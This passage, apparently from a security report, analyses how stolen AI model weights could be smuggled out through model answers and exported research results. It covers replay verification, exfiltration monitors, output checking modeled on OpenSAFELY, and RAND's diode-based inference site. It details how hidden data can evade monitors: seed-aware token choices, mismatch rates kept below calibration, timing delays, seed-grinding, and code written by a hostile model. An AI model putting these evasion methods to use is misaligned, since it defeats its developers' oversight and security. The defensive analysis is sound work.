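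In the paper's main text, outside attackers can choose the seeds, but according to an appendix, the protection degrades sharply if an attacker can do this. A developer should therefore generate the seeds itself. Replay covers only text that the model wrote, so charts, error logs and other exports need different checks.

The verification server needs its own copy of the weights, so it belongs on the high side, but it has little to send out. If 1 percent of answers carried hidden data, a random sample of about 460 would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 would have the same chance of including at least 100. A service that sends a terabyte a day in two-kilobyte answers sends 500 million answers, so the larger sample is about 0.0025 percent of a day's output. One-bit verdicts on all 12,460 answers would take about 1.6 kilobytes.

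Replay normally happens after the answer has left. The verifier therefore has to be fast enough to catch a thief who stops disguising the data and sends as much as the cap allows, or the company has to hold each answer until it passes. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues suggest holding answers as an option, with the model writing a new answer whenever one fails. At the speeds above, replaying all the answers would take roughly a tenth to a third as much computing as writing them. Holding answers would also make customers wait longer for the first words.

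### The half-percent limit

The team tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For each token, software estimated how likely it was that rounding could explain the choice. It labeled a token safe if rounding explained it well, suspicious if rounding didn't but the token was among the model's top few choices before the random numbers were applied, and dangerous otherwise. A choice among the top eight can carry at most three bits, so a thief can still send only a limited amount of data through each suspicious token.

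On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model, this left less than 0.5 percent of the maximum capacity, or about 0.086 bits per token. That slows exfiltration by a factor of more than 200, so by the paper's estimate, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻² (1 percent) for this result, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent (0.01 percent). No results table settles which is correct, but the charts plot the rate in percent, so the abstract probably omits a percent sign. Cankaya and colleagues also read the rate as 0.01 percent. At that rate, only one 500-token answer in 20 would contain an honest token labeled dangerous, compared with an average of five per answer at 1 percent. The lower rate would be based on at most 25 mislabeled tokens, because 500 answers contain no more than 250,000 tokens.

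The factor of 200 also depends on the baseline, which is a thief who can send any token, including gibberish that a simple filter would stop. Brown and colleagues estimate that only a tenth of the bits in ordinary text can carry hidden data. Measured against a thief who keeps to ordinary text, the slowdown from replay is about 20 times.

The limit assumes, in the thief's favor, that an accomplice outside can work out exactly which tokens the verifier would accept. This requires the seed and very close knowledge of the model's probabilities. Other conditions could make the limit too low. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that an attacker who chooses the prompts can double the capacity, which cuts the slowdown to a factor of about 100. The team also didn't test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up answers by having a small model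 draft tokens that the large one accepts or rejects. Some versions accept any sufficiently likely draft token, which would leave more room for hidden data.

### Adding up evidence over many answers

A single flagged token is weak evidence of hidden data. A company that replayed a terabyte of text a day, or about 250 billion tokens, would get 25 million false flags daily even at the 0.01 percent rate. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues let each company decide how to combine the flags into an alarm.

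Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) worked out a rule for this in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. (Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote both earlier replay papers.) For each complete answer, their monitor checks whether the server sent a wrong token where the right one had a clear lead. Honest servers seldom do this, because rounding mostly affects near-ties. The monitor first estimates from trusted traffic how often it happens, then keeps a running score that starts at 1.

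Suppose 20 percent of honest answers contain such a mismatch. At the largest step the monitor allows, an answer with a mismatch triples the score and an answer without one halves it. On honest traffic the average factor is

0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow. Five mismatched answers in a row would raise it to 243. The alarm goes off at 200, and a theorem from 1939 guarantees that honest traffic has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever getting there, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another half percent for bad luck in the initial estimate gives an overall false-alarm limit of 1 percent. The real monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a clear lead.

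They tested it on four models against two kinds of attacker. One attacker doesn't know the seed and so can't tell which token the verifier expects. The other knows it and changes tokens only at near-ties, where honest servers also differ. Each test used 1,000 streams of 250 answers. The last three columns give the hidden bits per token and the share of streams that set off the alarm.

| Model | Honest answers with any mismatch | Seed unknown: median answers until alarm | Seed known, lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
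|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 0.007: 0% | 0.018: 46% | 0.036: 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 0.010: 0% | 0.024: 0% | 0.046: 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 0.010: 6% | 0.026: 100% | 0.047: 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0.007: 0% | 0.017: 0% | 0.030: 0% |

The monitor flagged every stream from the attacker who lacked the seed and raised no false alarms on honest streams. At the answer lengths tested, that attacker would have sent roughly 130 to 740 bits by the time of the median alarm, enough for at most two encryption keys.

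Knowing the seed helps the attacker a great deal, especially on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only some of their subnetworks, called experts. A small rounding difference may send a token to different experts and so become a large difference, which would give an attacker more room to hide data. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but unproved, since they tested only four models. The effect would matter in practice because large models such as DeepSeek-V4 have the same design.

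Watching for longer would catch some of the missed streams, but perhaps not all. The score tends to grow only when mismatches are more common than the monitor's cautious estimate for honest traffic. If 75 percent of honest answers contain a mismatch and the monitor estimates this from 125 answers, as in the experiment, its cautious estimate is about 86 percent. A thief who keeps the mismatch rate below that may never set off the alarm. With 12,500 answers the cautious estimate would fall to about 76 percent, so a company could improve on the published results just by collecting more trusted traffic.

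Other features of the test made detection easier than it would be in a real service. Every answer in an attack stream carried hidden data, and the monitor replayed every one. If a thief used only one answer in a hundred, the extra mismatches would be hard to see in the total, although separate scores for each customer or server might reveal them. The researchers also generated answers one at a time, so varying batch sizes added no noise. The 1 percent limit holds only while the prompts, model, chips and software match those of the trusted period, so a company would have to recalibrate whenever its customers began sending different kinds of prompts.

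In the attacks as tested, the accomplice needed the service to report the probabilities of the top tokens, which Anthropic's interface doesn't do. Withholding these probabilities would block those attacks, but probably not slower ones.

For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues turned the earlier labels into an alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. It went off on nearly every honest stream and never on the attack without the seed. The false alarms are consistent with the published rate of 0.01 percent, at which about seven of the roughly 70,000 tokens in 250 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B would be labelled dangerous. The alarm missed the attack because the attacker always chose among the model's top tokens, which are labelled suspicious at worst. An alarm that also counted suspicious tokens might have caught it, so the result doesn't refute the half-percent limit, but it shows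 that the limit holds only if somebody responds when suspicious tokens become more common than usual.

### What still leaks

The highest rate on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the monitor caught nothing, was 0.03 bits per token. A terabyte of text per day, at four bytes per token, would then leak

250 billion × 0.03 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.94 gigabytes per day.

At about a gigabyte a day, a thief would need nearly three years to extract a one-terabyte model. If the thief can first compress it to a sixteenth of its size, extraction takes about two months. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

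| Hidden bits per token | Where the rate comes from | Leak per day | 1 TB model | Copy at 1/16 of the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.086 | Half-percent limit | 2.7 GB | 1 year | 23 days |
| 0.046 | OLMoE-1B-7B, 2% of streams caught | 1.4 GB | 1.9 years | 6 weeks |
| 0.03 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, none caught | 0.94 GB | 2.9 years | 2 months |
| 0.007 | Lowest rate tested | 0.2 GB | 12.5 years | 9 months |

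All these times assume that the thief controls every answer the company sends and that no alarm goes off in that time. A thief who controls only 1 percent of the answers would need about 18 years for the compressed copy at 0.03 bits per token. Every time in the table would halve if the company sent two-byte token numbers instead of text, because a terabyte would then hold twice as many tokens.

Redwood Research proposed compressing the answers before they leave. This allows a tighter cap on outgoing data but doesn't reduce this leak, because lossless compression preserves every token, including the ones the thief picked to carry weight data.

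A larger service also leaks data faster. The fully used cluster of 200,000 chips that Cankaya and colleagues consider produces about 140 times as much text as the table assumes. At 0.03 bits per token, it would leak a terabyte in about eight days.

At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 256-bit key takes only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens, so an inference server should hold no key that would be useful to an outsider.

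### Reducing the noise

A thief would have less room to hide data if honest servers' outputs differed less. Batch-invariant software reduces this variation by giving a request the same result whichever other requests share its batch. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a version that took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing batch-invariant modes. One of the models they ran was Qwen3-30B-A3B, on which the monitor had missed every stream from the attacker with the seed.

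Results can also differ for reasons other than batching. *Vosti* (2026) tested the batch-invariant modes of two popular serving programs, varying how the programs split up long prompts, whether they reused earlier work, and whether they wrote an answer token by token or processed it in one pass. Both programs still produced mismatches. Mismatches between token-by-token writing and one-pass processing would cause a verifier the most trouble, because replay relies on the single pass to save compute. *Vosti* also presents a system designed to give identical results in all these cases.

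The verifier should also use the same chips as the inference server. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted results from two generations of Nvidia chips as honest, the wider range of allowed results hid a small change in Qwen3-30B-A3B's settings. With matching chips, they detected the change within a few thousand tokens. Cankaya and colleagues suggest logging the software versions and the make-up of every batch so that the verifier can repeat the exact calculation.

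A developer could also move the random choice of each token off the inference server. Cankaya and colleagues describe a trusted device that would receive about 50 candidate scores for each token and send back the chosen token. They estimate that this would add microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds. They proposed the device to mask rounding differences with a little extra noise, but it could also keep the seed secret. A thief would then be in the same position as the attacker whom the monitor caught within a median of 14 answers or fewer. The inference server could still send the device false scores, so the developer would have to keep replaying answers.

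## Releasing experiment results from a closed research environment

Researchers also want to export results that can't be checked by replay, such as tables, loss curves, plots and logs, and somebody has to decide which may leave. Health-data services have done this for years. Their analysts work on patient records inside a closed computer system, and staff check every result before releasing it.

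### From request to release

The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on patient records from England's National Health Service. Researchers never handle the records directly. They write their code using randomly generated dummy data, and the platform then runs the finished code on the real records (Bennett Institute, 2025).

The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) describes how results leave a secure environment that holds patient data. The researcher views the results inside the environment, removes anything that might identify a patient, and fills in a form explaining each file. Two checkers then review the files and mark each one as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. The files leave only when both approve. The checkers are experienced data scientists who have taken a course and passed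 an exam. Neither they nor the researcher can see the patient records.

The service received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, according to the Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023). The monthly number rose from under ten to more than 40, and the median request contained five files. Checkers answered 49 percent of requests within two days and 91 percent within seven, though the answer could be that changes were needed. Requests spent most of that time waiting. When reviewers logged their work on 75 requests, about 95 percent took them less than half an hour.

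An AI company would have many more requests. If 1,000 researchers each made one a day, and two checkers each spent ten minutes on each request, checking would take about 42 full-time staff. A two-day wait would also seriously slow a team that designs each experiment after seeing the results of the last one.

### What may leave

OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* limits tables to 5,000 rows and files to 16 megabytes. It allows images but recommends releasing the numbers behind a chart, because checkers can read a table more easily and the researcher can redraw the chart outside. Researchers may request error logs only in exceptional cases. Until the checkers release a result, nobody may read it aloud to a colleague, copy it onto paper or share it on a screen.

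Some of these rules came from experience. OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* explains that OpenSAFELY used to release log files more freely, but the results were mixed with warning messages. Web-page reports were also awkward because they could contain embedded scripts. OpenSAFELY now asks for each result in its own file, in a standard format.

The rules for numbers protect small groups of patients. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* gives an example in which one table shows 8 people aged 21 to 30 with heart disease, and another, covering only men, shows 7. Anyone who subtracts one from the other learns that exactly one woman in that age group has heart disease. OpenSAFELY therefore removes every count of 7 or less and recommends rounding the rest to the nearest 5, so the 7 disappears and the 8 becomes 10.

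OpenSAFELY adopted rounding to protect privacy, but rounding also leaves less room for hidden data. Rounding to the nearest 5 cuts the number of possible values to a fifth, which removes about 2.3 bits from each count.

### Software as the first checker

SACRO, short for Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs, is free software that does part of the checkers' work. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes how a researcher adds the prefix "acro" to an ordinary command for making a table. The software then makes the table and tests each cell. By default, a cell fails if it covers fewer than ten people or companies, or if the two largest account for more than 90 percent of the cell's total. A pass means only that the table met these minimum tests, and a person still decides whether to release it.

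The Grampian Data Safe Haven in Scotland tried SACRO on files from old projects and found it as accurate as a human checker, according to Smith, Albashir and colleagues in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*. But the software supports few kinds of plots, and it doesn't compare outputs with each other, so it would miss the subtraction in the heart disease example.

Comparing a new release with earlier ones is hard for anyone. *Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020) calls the general problem unsolvable in theory, because any past or future release might supply the missing number. Checking a new table against 1,000 earlier ones takes 1,000 comparisons, but checking it against every pair takes 499,500 and every group of three about 166 million. Counting outgoing bytes is easier, since an AI company only has to add up the sizes of its releases. Some national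 statistics offices already count output volume for a different reason. The Dutch office, for example, charges researchers for output beyond a free allowance.

### When the sender may be hostile

The biggest difference between checking outputs from health data services and from AI clusters is whom the checkers can trust. In *Setting up output checking processes*, a guide for data services, Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024) assume that researchers don't falsify results to extract data, don't hide information in their files and tell the truth when they ask for an exception. They call these assumptions reasonable and say there is good evidence for them. Health checkers mainly guard against carelessness. In an AI cluster, a state's hostile program may have written the file, even if the researcher who submits it is honest.

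OpenSAFELY's size limit keeps files readable, but it would do little to stop someone from stealing a model's weights. Forty requests a month, each with five 16-megabyte files, would release 3.2 gigabytes a month. At that rate, a thief could remove a 72-gigabyte compressed copy of a one-terabyte model in less than two years.

SACRO's automatic tests run on the machine that produces the results, so an attacker who controlled that machine could forge a pass. An AI company would need to run its tests on a separate guard.

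Exceptions are risky too, because the checker has to weigh a free-text request, like the sample in the SACRO paper. Green and colleagues still recommend letting researchers argue for exceptions, because fixed rules block too much good research. An AI company could allow them if it counted their full size against the same byte budget as everything else.

Health checkers also explain their rejections so that researchers make fewer mistakes next time. A checker at an AI company could explain a rejection by talking to the researcher, which would keep the explanation away from any hostile program in the cluster.

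### A thousand metrics a minute

Numbers are the easiest results to control. Suppose a training run reports 1,000 metrics every minute, such as losses and memory use, and stores each as a 32-bit number. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the reports come to

1,000 × 1,440 × 4 bytes = 5.76 megabytes per day.

Most of the bits in a 32-bit loss value are of no use to the researcher. About 42,000 different 32-bit numbers round to a loss of 2.31, so a hostile program could hide 15 bits of data in its choice among them without changing the two decimal places that people look at.

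The guard can prevent this by sending one byte per metric. A byte has 256 possible values, enough to cover losses from 1.50 to 4.05 in steps of 0.01. A loss of 2.31478 rounds to 2.31, which is 81 steps above the minimum, so the guard sends 81. If the researcher needs finer detail late in the run, the guard can switch to a narrower range, such as 2.200 to 2.455 in steps of 0.001. Either way, the total falls to 1.44 megabytes per day.

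The program could still report a false loss, so all eight bits must count against the budget. The table shows how long a theft would take if every released bit were stolen data.

| Report | Bytes per day | 1 TB model | 72 GB copy | 1 MB of training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 metrics a minute, 32 bits each | 5.76 MB | 475 years | 34 years | 4 hours |
| 1,000 metrics a minute, 8 bits each | 1.44 MB | 1,900 years | 137 years | 17 hours |
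| 1,000 metrics an hour, 8 bits each | 24 KB | 114,000 years | 8,200 years | 6 weeks |
| 20 metrics an hour, 8 bits each | 480 bytes | 5.7 million years | 411,000 years | 5.7 years |

Even the 32-bit version does not seriously threaten the weights. Rounding matters more for training code than for the weights, but sending fewer reports helps more than rounding. None of the four would protect an encryption key, since a 256-bit key fits into 32 one-byte metrics.

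These totals hold only if the guard allows just one way to write each report, called a canonical format. A program that writes its own text file can put one half as 0.5, .5, 0.50 or 5e-1, and that choice can carry two bits of hidden data. The order of 20 columns can carry 61 bits, and the order of 1,000 rows can carry more than a kilobyte. A missing value can carry nearly 24 bits, because the standard 32-bit floating-point format has almost 16.8 million codes that all mean "not a number". The guard has to fix the order of rows and columns and the number of digits, use one code for missing values, and choose the file name and sending time itself.

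### Plots, logs and code

A plot takes up much more space than the data it shows. An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has three color values per pixel, and changing the last bit of each value could hide 225 kilobytes of data without any visible effect. The 1,000 points of a curve plotted in that image would fit in one kilobyte. OpenSAFELY advises releasing the numbers and drawing the chart outside, and this advice is therefore even better for an AI company.

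Long logs should stay inside, as they mostly do at OpenSAFELY. If an engineer outside needs to know why a job failed, the guard could send a number from a list of 256 known errors. If the error isn't on the list, a person on the high side would need to read the log and write a short description.

OpenSAFELY largely avoids the problem of exporting code because researchers write it outside and send it in. An AI company can do the same with code that people write, but code that a model writes inside the cluster is harder to export safely. The guard could strip the comments, rename the variables in a fixed order and reformat every line, but the model's choices about how to solve the problem can still carry data. The code could also do harm when somebody runs it outside. Green and colleagues think one checker is enough for code, which makes sense for a researcher's statistics script but not for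 a program that a hostile model may have written.

### Why checking can't find everything

A sender who can choose among *N* acceptable files, like a model choosing among *N* possible answers, can convey at most log₂ *N* bits. A report of 1,000 one-byte metrics has 256¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so it can carry up to 8,000 bits.

A hostile program can leak data through reports that look normal, so a checker cannot reliably reduce leaks by rejecting odd ones. Suppose an experiment's score varies a little with the random seed. The program first encrypts its message, which makes the bits look random. It then runs the experiment with one seed after another and reports the first result whose hash begins with the next four bits of the message. This takes about 16 tries on average. The reported score is genuine, and over many reports the scores vary just as honest ones would. A checker that knows only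 what honest results look like therefore cannot detect the message by testing the file.

A program could encode data in a result by repeating a randomized calculation until the last digits matched the intended bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of tries, so an experiment that takes a day can't carry much data this way. But some quick calculations also use random numbers. Statistical software often estimates a margin of error by repeatedly drawing random samples from the data, and a program could rerun that whole procedure thousands of times to get the digits it needed.

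That leaves the defender two ways to set a firm limit. One is to shrink the set of acceptable files through rounding, fixed formats and fewer reports. The other is to recompute the result on a trusted machine and accept only what matches. If the result depends on a seed, the trusted machine must also choose the seed in advance, because otherwise a score obtained by hand-picking the seed would still match. *Prevent Exfiltration*, the part of the SL5 Standard on outbound data, asks companies to monitor for steganography, but only in addition to the hardware cap.

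### What a trusted machine can recompute

Rounding makes recomputation more useful because two uncompromised machines may get slightly different losses but will usually agree after rounding. If their results differ by up to 0.0001 and the guard rounds to steps of 0.01, only about 2 percent of metrics lie close enough to a boundary to round either way. In a report of 1,000 metrics, about 20 could then carry one bit each. The report's capacity falls from 8,000 bits to about 20, or from 1.44 megabytes a day to 3.6 kilobytes.

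The cost depends on the result. The table assumes $2 per chip-hour and, for the test, 2,000 tokens per second per chip.

| Result | Cost of recomputing it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Table made from stored measurements | Seconds on an ordinary processor | Whether the measurements are genuine |
| Score on a 500-task test | Up to $71 | Tasks that depend on timing |
| Loss curve of a run like Olmo's | $2.3 million for all of it, $23,000 for 1 percent | Small rounding differences that grow over many steps |
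| Activation dump | One pass of the text through the model | The last digits of each number |
| Dataset written by a model | A tenth to a third of the cost of writing it | Choices between nearly tied tokens |
| Chip speeds, temperatures and crashes | Impossible | Everything, so only rounding helps |

Recomputing a test score is practical, but the pass-or-fail results take up only 63 bytes, so a company might prefer to count those against its byte budget. To check a loss curve, it could rerun short stretches of training from saved checkpoints. At one byte per reading, a program would have to falsify about 500 readings to smuggle out half a kilobyte. If the trusted machine then recomputed a random 1 percent of the whole curve, it would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one false reading.

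Recomputation helps less with activation dumps because they are so large. At the earlier figure of 10,000 bytes per token per layer, a million tokens produce 10 gigabytes for one layer. If the trusted machine has to ignore just the last bit of every 16-bit number, a thief can hide 625 megabytes in that dump.

### Honest results that reveal too much

A dump of activations can also reveal weights without containing a hidden message. Many parts of a model multiply an input list of numbers by a table of weights to produce an output list. If both lists have 5,000 numbers, the table has 25 million weights. Someone who has the input and output lists for 5,000 sufficiently different tokens can solve for the table, at least approximately. Those lists take up 100 megabytes and the weights 50, so this method requires exporting twice as much data as copying the weights directly. But the dump would pass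 a check that recomputes the activations, because they would match perfectly. This is another reason to let activations leave only as summaries.

Large datasets written by the protected model raise a similar concern. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because a competitor could use them to train an imitation. Replay can show that the model wrote a billion tokens of worked solutions, but releasing them would still give a competitor useful training data.

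Research findings can be valuable even when they take up very little data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, warns that the ideas behind better training are compact enough to leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Two genuine loss curves, one with a new method and one without, could show in two kilobytes that the method works.

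Any byte budget large enough for researchers to work with would let two kilobytes through. A reviewer has to understand the experiment and decide who needs to see it, which is closer to what OpenSAFELY's checkers do than to counting bits. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing information among small groups so that few people know a complete method. The reviewer could apply this recommendation by releasing the two curves only to the team working on that method.

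## RAND's secure inference data center

Under the SL5 Standard, a customer's prompt can't reach a Weight Enclave over a network, so a company that follows the standard needs another way to serve customers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a separate site, built to SL5 and used only for inference. The site would protect the weights, the algorithms and the users' data with partitioned systems, one-way diodes and formally verified protocols. It would do much the same job as the tamper-resistant box RAND suggested in 2024, which would keep weights inside and let only answers out, but at the scale of a building.

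### Leaving things out

RAND calls its method "concept-to-circuit" and stresses minimal, purpose-built features. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a presentation from March 2026, shows how such a design can arise. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young used a method from safety engineering to work out how to protect an AI data center from a state. They listed the steps the site performs, cut every step and feature it could do without, and then worked out what constraints the rest needed. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, restricted physical inputs, very few people on site, and a service that tolerates delays and interruptions. They compare it to a factory. They think adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside".

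An ordinary inference server has remote login, automatic updates, monitoring programs and support for dozens of network protocols. A site that only answers text prompts could drop nearly all of this, leaving an attacker fewer ways in and the designers less code to verify.

### One prompt and one answer

This is one way RAND's elements could fit together, though RAND's own partitions may differ. A front desk on the low side handles accounts and connections to users. The high side has three partitions: an intake that checks prompts, a model hall that holds the weights, and a release desk that checks answers. Diodes connect them.

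| Link | Direction | What a proof could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Front desk to intake | Inward | No malformed prompt can make the intake run the sender's code |
| Intake to model hall | Inward | Each request has a new number and contains only one user's text |
| Intake to release desk | Within the high side | The link carries only request numbers |
| Model hall to release desk | Outward | The release desk accepts only valid tokens, up to a set length, for an open request |
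| Release desk to front desk | Outward | Each answer carries its own request's number, and the total stays under the limit |

Suppose an emergency planner uploads a 20-page report on local hospitals and asks which ones can take burn patients. The front desk checks the planner's account, numbers the request 812 and sends the text, about 60 kilobytes, through the first diode, which takes half a millisecond at one gigabit per second. The intake checks the length and the characters, converts the text into about 15,000 token numbers and passes them to the model hall. The intake sends the release desk only the number 812.

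The model writes a 500-token answer in about ten seconds. The release desk checks that request 812 is open, converts the tokens back into text, sends two kilobytes to the front desk and closes the request. The front desk forwards the answer to the planner.

A diode can't send back confirmation that a prompt arrived, so the answer also serves as that confirmation. If no answer arrives within a minute, the front desk can resend the prompt under a new number. It can also avoid overloading the model hall by limiting open requests to, say, 1,000.

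Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. A simple proof about the release desk might count the requests received (*r*), the answers released (*a*) and the requests still open (*o*). All three start at zero. A new request adds one to *r* and to *o*. Releasing an answer adds one to *a* and subtracts one from *o*, and the program does this only when *o* is above zero. After every step, therefore,

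*r* = *a* + *o*

Since *o* is never negative, *a* can't exceed *r*. If no answer may be longer than 8 kilobytes, a million requests can release at most 8 gigabytes, even if an attacker controls every machine in the model hall.

The proof covers only what the specification mentions. The specification allows any series of valid tokens within the length limit, so hostile software could still hide weight data in the wording of an answer. The company would therefore still need replay checks. The proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as the designers modeled it.

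RAND would use formal methods for the high-assurance components. The RAND center behind the report also funded Galois' *High Voltage*, a project to verify about 1,200 lines of code with the help of AI. The code performs the opening handshake of WireGuard, an encryption protocol built into Linux. Pydiode, the short diode program from the earlier tests, is about 50% longer than this code, and the outside libraries that lidi uses are over 700 times as long. A company that wants proofs within a reasonable time should therefore keep the programs at the diodes very short.

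### Why two diodes are still a two-way connection

Like any pair of opposed diodes, the fibers in this layout form a loop, so an attacker could request and receive stolen weights without light traveling backward on any fiber. Suppose a state has planted a hostile program in the serving software, and an accomplice has an ordinary account. When the accomplice sends a prompt containing an agreed phrase and the number 17, the program hides the seventeenth piece of the weights in the answer. The accomplice then asks for piece 18.

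Story and den Besten cite the Bell–LaPadula model, under which a system that no information can leave keeps its secrets even after an attacker takes it over. An inward diode on its own therefore guarantees secrecy. They also cite the Biba model, under which less trusted systems can't corrupt a system that receives nothing from them, so an outward diode on its own guarantees integrity. The loop uses both diodes, so its hardware alone provides neither guarantee, and the site has to rely on its proofs, guards and outbound cap.

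The pair of diodes is still better than a firewall. A firewall enforces its rules in software, so an attacker who exploits a bug in it can change the rules and send anything across the link in either direction, perhaps straight to the servers that hold the weights. Software cannot reverse the direction of a diode. In the example layout, an attacker whose prompt took over the intake would control a machine that holds no weights and has no direct link to the outside. To steal the weights, the attacker would also have to take over the model hall and then get the weights past the release desk.

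The two directions can also run at different speeds. A company could install a 10-gigabit diode for prompts and a 100-megabit diode for answers.

Another way to restore the secrecy guarantee is to remove the outward link and put the user next to the model. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (2026) describes a terminal that runs its model locally and receives outside data over a one-way broadcast or a diode. Srinivasan and Vasu, who wrote the paper, have filed for a patent on parts of the design. The user reads answers on the terminal, so none have to cross a network. But every terminal contains a copy of the weights, and a one-terabyte model would need a rack of chips beside every user. A government could instead build a reading room at the data center, if its analysts were willing to travel there.

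### How fast the outward link has to be

A large text service that sends out a terabyte per day needs an average speed of

10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 93 megabits per second.

If peak demand is twice the average, the service needs about 185 megabits per second, and a certified one-gigabit diode is more than enough. A 100-gigabit outward link would have about a thousand times the capacity that average traffic needs. It would also let a thief who controlled the release desk remove a one-terabyte model in 80 seconds, compared with 2.2 hours at one gigabit and 22 hours at 100 megabits. The company should therefore buy the slowest outward diode that can handle its peak, and set its outbound cap below the diode's speed if it can.

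RAND's intended users would need far less. If 10,000 officials each received 100 two-kilobyte answers per working day, the site would send out 2 gigabytes a day, or 44 gigabytes in a month of 22 working days, just under the 50-gigabyte limit in RAND's 2024 report for data leaving an SL5 cluster.

The table adds images, sound and video for the same 10,000 users, using the sizes Brown and colleagues assumed. The last column shows how long a thief would need to remove a terabyte by taking over all that traffic.

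| What each user receives per day | Total per day | Average speed | Time to remove 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 text answers | 2 GB | 185 kb/s | 500 days |
| Also one image | 17 GB | 1.6 Mb/s | 59 days |
| Also 30 minutes of voice | 0.3 TB | 28 Mb/s | 3 days |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 12 TB | 1.1 Gb/s | 2 hours |

One certified 10-gigabit diode could carry even the video, so link speed isn't the obstacle here either. But a thief could hide a lot of stolen data in that much traffic. Replay checks might reduce how much, but the experiments on them used only text.

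Incoming media causes much less trouble because it doesn't widen the outbound path. A one-gigabyte, hour-long video crosses a one-gigabit-per-second inward diode in eight seconds. As with training images, the company would probably want to decode incoming media on the low side. The design suits a model that accepts images as input and produces only text.

### Streaming, agents and caches

Chat services usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds, but the reader can start almost at once. Sending each token as it appears also reveals when the model produced it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* lists token delays among the ways to smuggle out a message.

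A hostile program could leak one bit per token by sending each token either on time or a hundredth of a second late. That is over 30 times the 0.03 bits per token that got past the replay monitor through the wording of answers. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day would leak 31 gigabytes a day this way, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in about a month. Replaying the answers would not detect the leak, because every word would be correct.

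The release desk can hide these delays by holding each answer until it is complete, which also leaves time to replay it. An analyst waiting for a two-page summary would hardly mind a ten-second delay, but it would make spoken conversation impossible. Sending the text in one-second batches would be a compromise, though a hostile program could still send out a little information by leaving some batches short.

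Agents make many round trips. Each command leaves through the release desk and runs on the low side, and its result returns through the intake. If every command waits one second for its batch, a 500-command task takes over eight minutes longer. Moving the tools to the high side would avoid the wait, but the site would have to run whatever code the model wrote, which defeats the purpose of fixed software. The low side is the more natural place for tools, since the user's files are already there. The company would still have to confine the tools, because a hostile model could send out commands that attack the user's computer.

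Connected services also fetch data while handling a request. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) mentions retrieval, in which software finds documents relevant to a prompt, and the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data. At an isolated site, the front desk could search for documents and attach them to the prompt before it goes in. This works when the user's question is enough to find the right documents. If the model has to read one document to know what to look for next, each further search takes another trip around the loop.

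Caching reduces inbound traffic more in long sessions, because many applications resend the whole conversation with each new message. A conversation that grows steadily to 512,000 tokens over 500 steps requires 512 megabytes of inbound text in total, or 2 megabytes if the site caches the earlier messages. A one-gigabit inward diode could carry about 21,000 such sessions a day without caching and over 5 million with it.

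Models also cache intermediate calculations so they don't have to process the same text twice. At 100 kilobytes per token, a full session would need 51 gigabytes, so the cache has to stay in the model hall. Sharing it between users would save computation, but a user could then infer from an unusually quick reply that someone else had sent the same document. Giving each user a separate cache or releasing all answers on a fixed schedule would prevent this.

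### Fixed software, new models and broken chips

Keeping software fixed is less of a limitation for inference than for training. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, points out that a service runs the same checkpoint for millions of requests. ByteDance's engineers, by contrast, updated their training code 31 times in one month.

Some changes can't wait for the next approved version, though. If users discover a prompt that gets the model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the company will want to block it within hours. It could put a filter at the front desk, which holds no weights and can run ordinary software. A security hole in the model hall is worse, because the company would have to choose between leaving it open, shutting the site down and installing a fix that nobody has fully tested.

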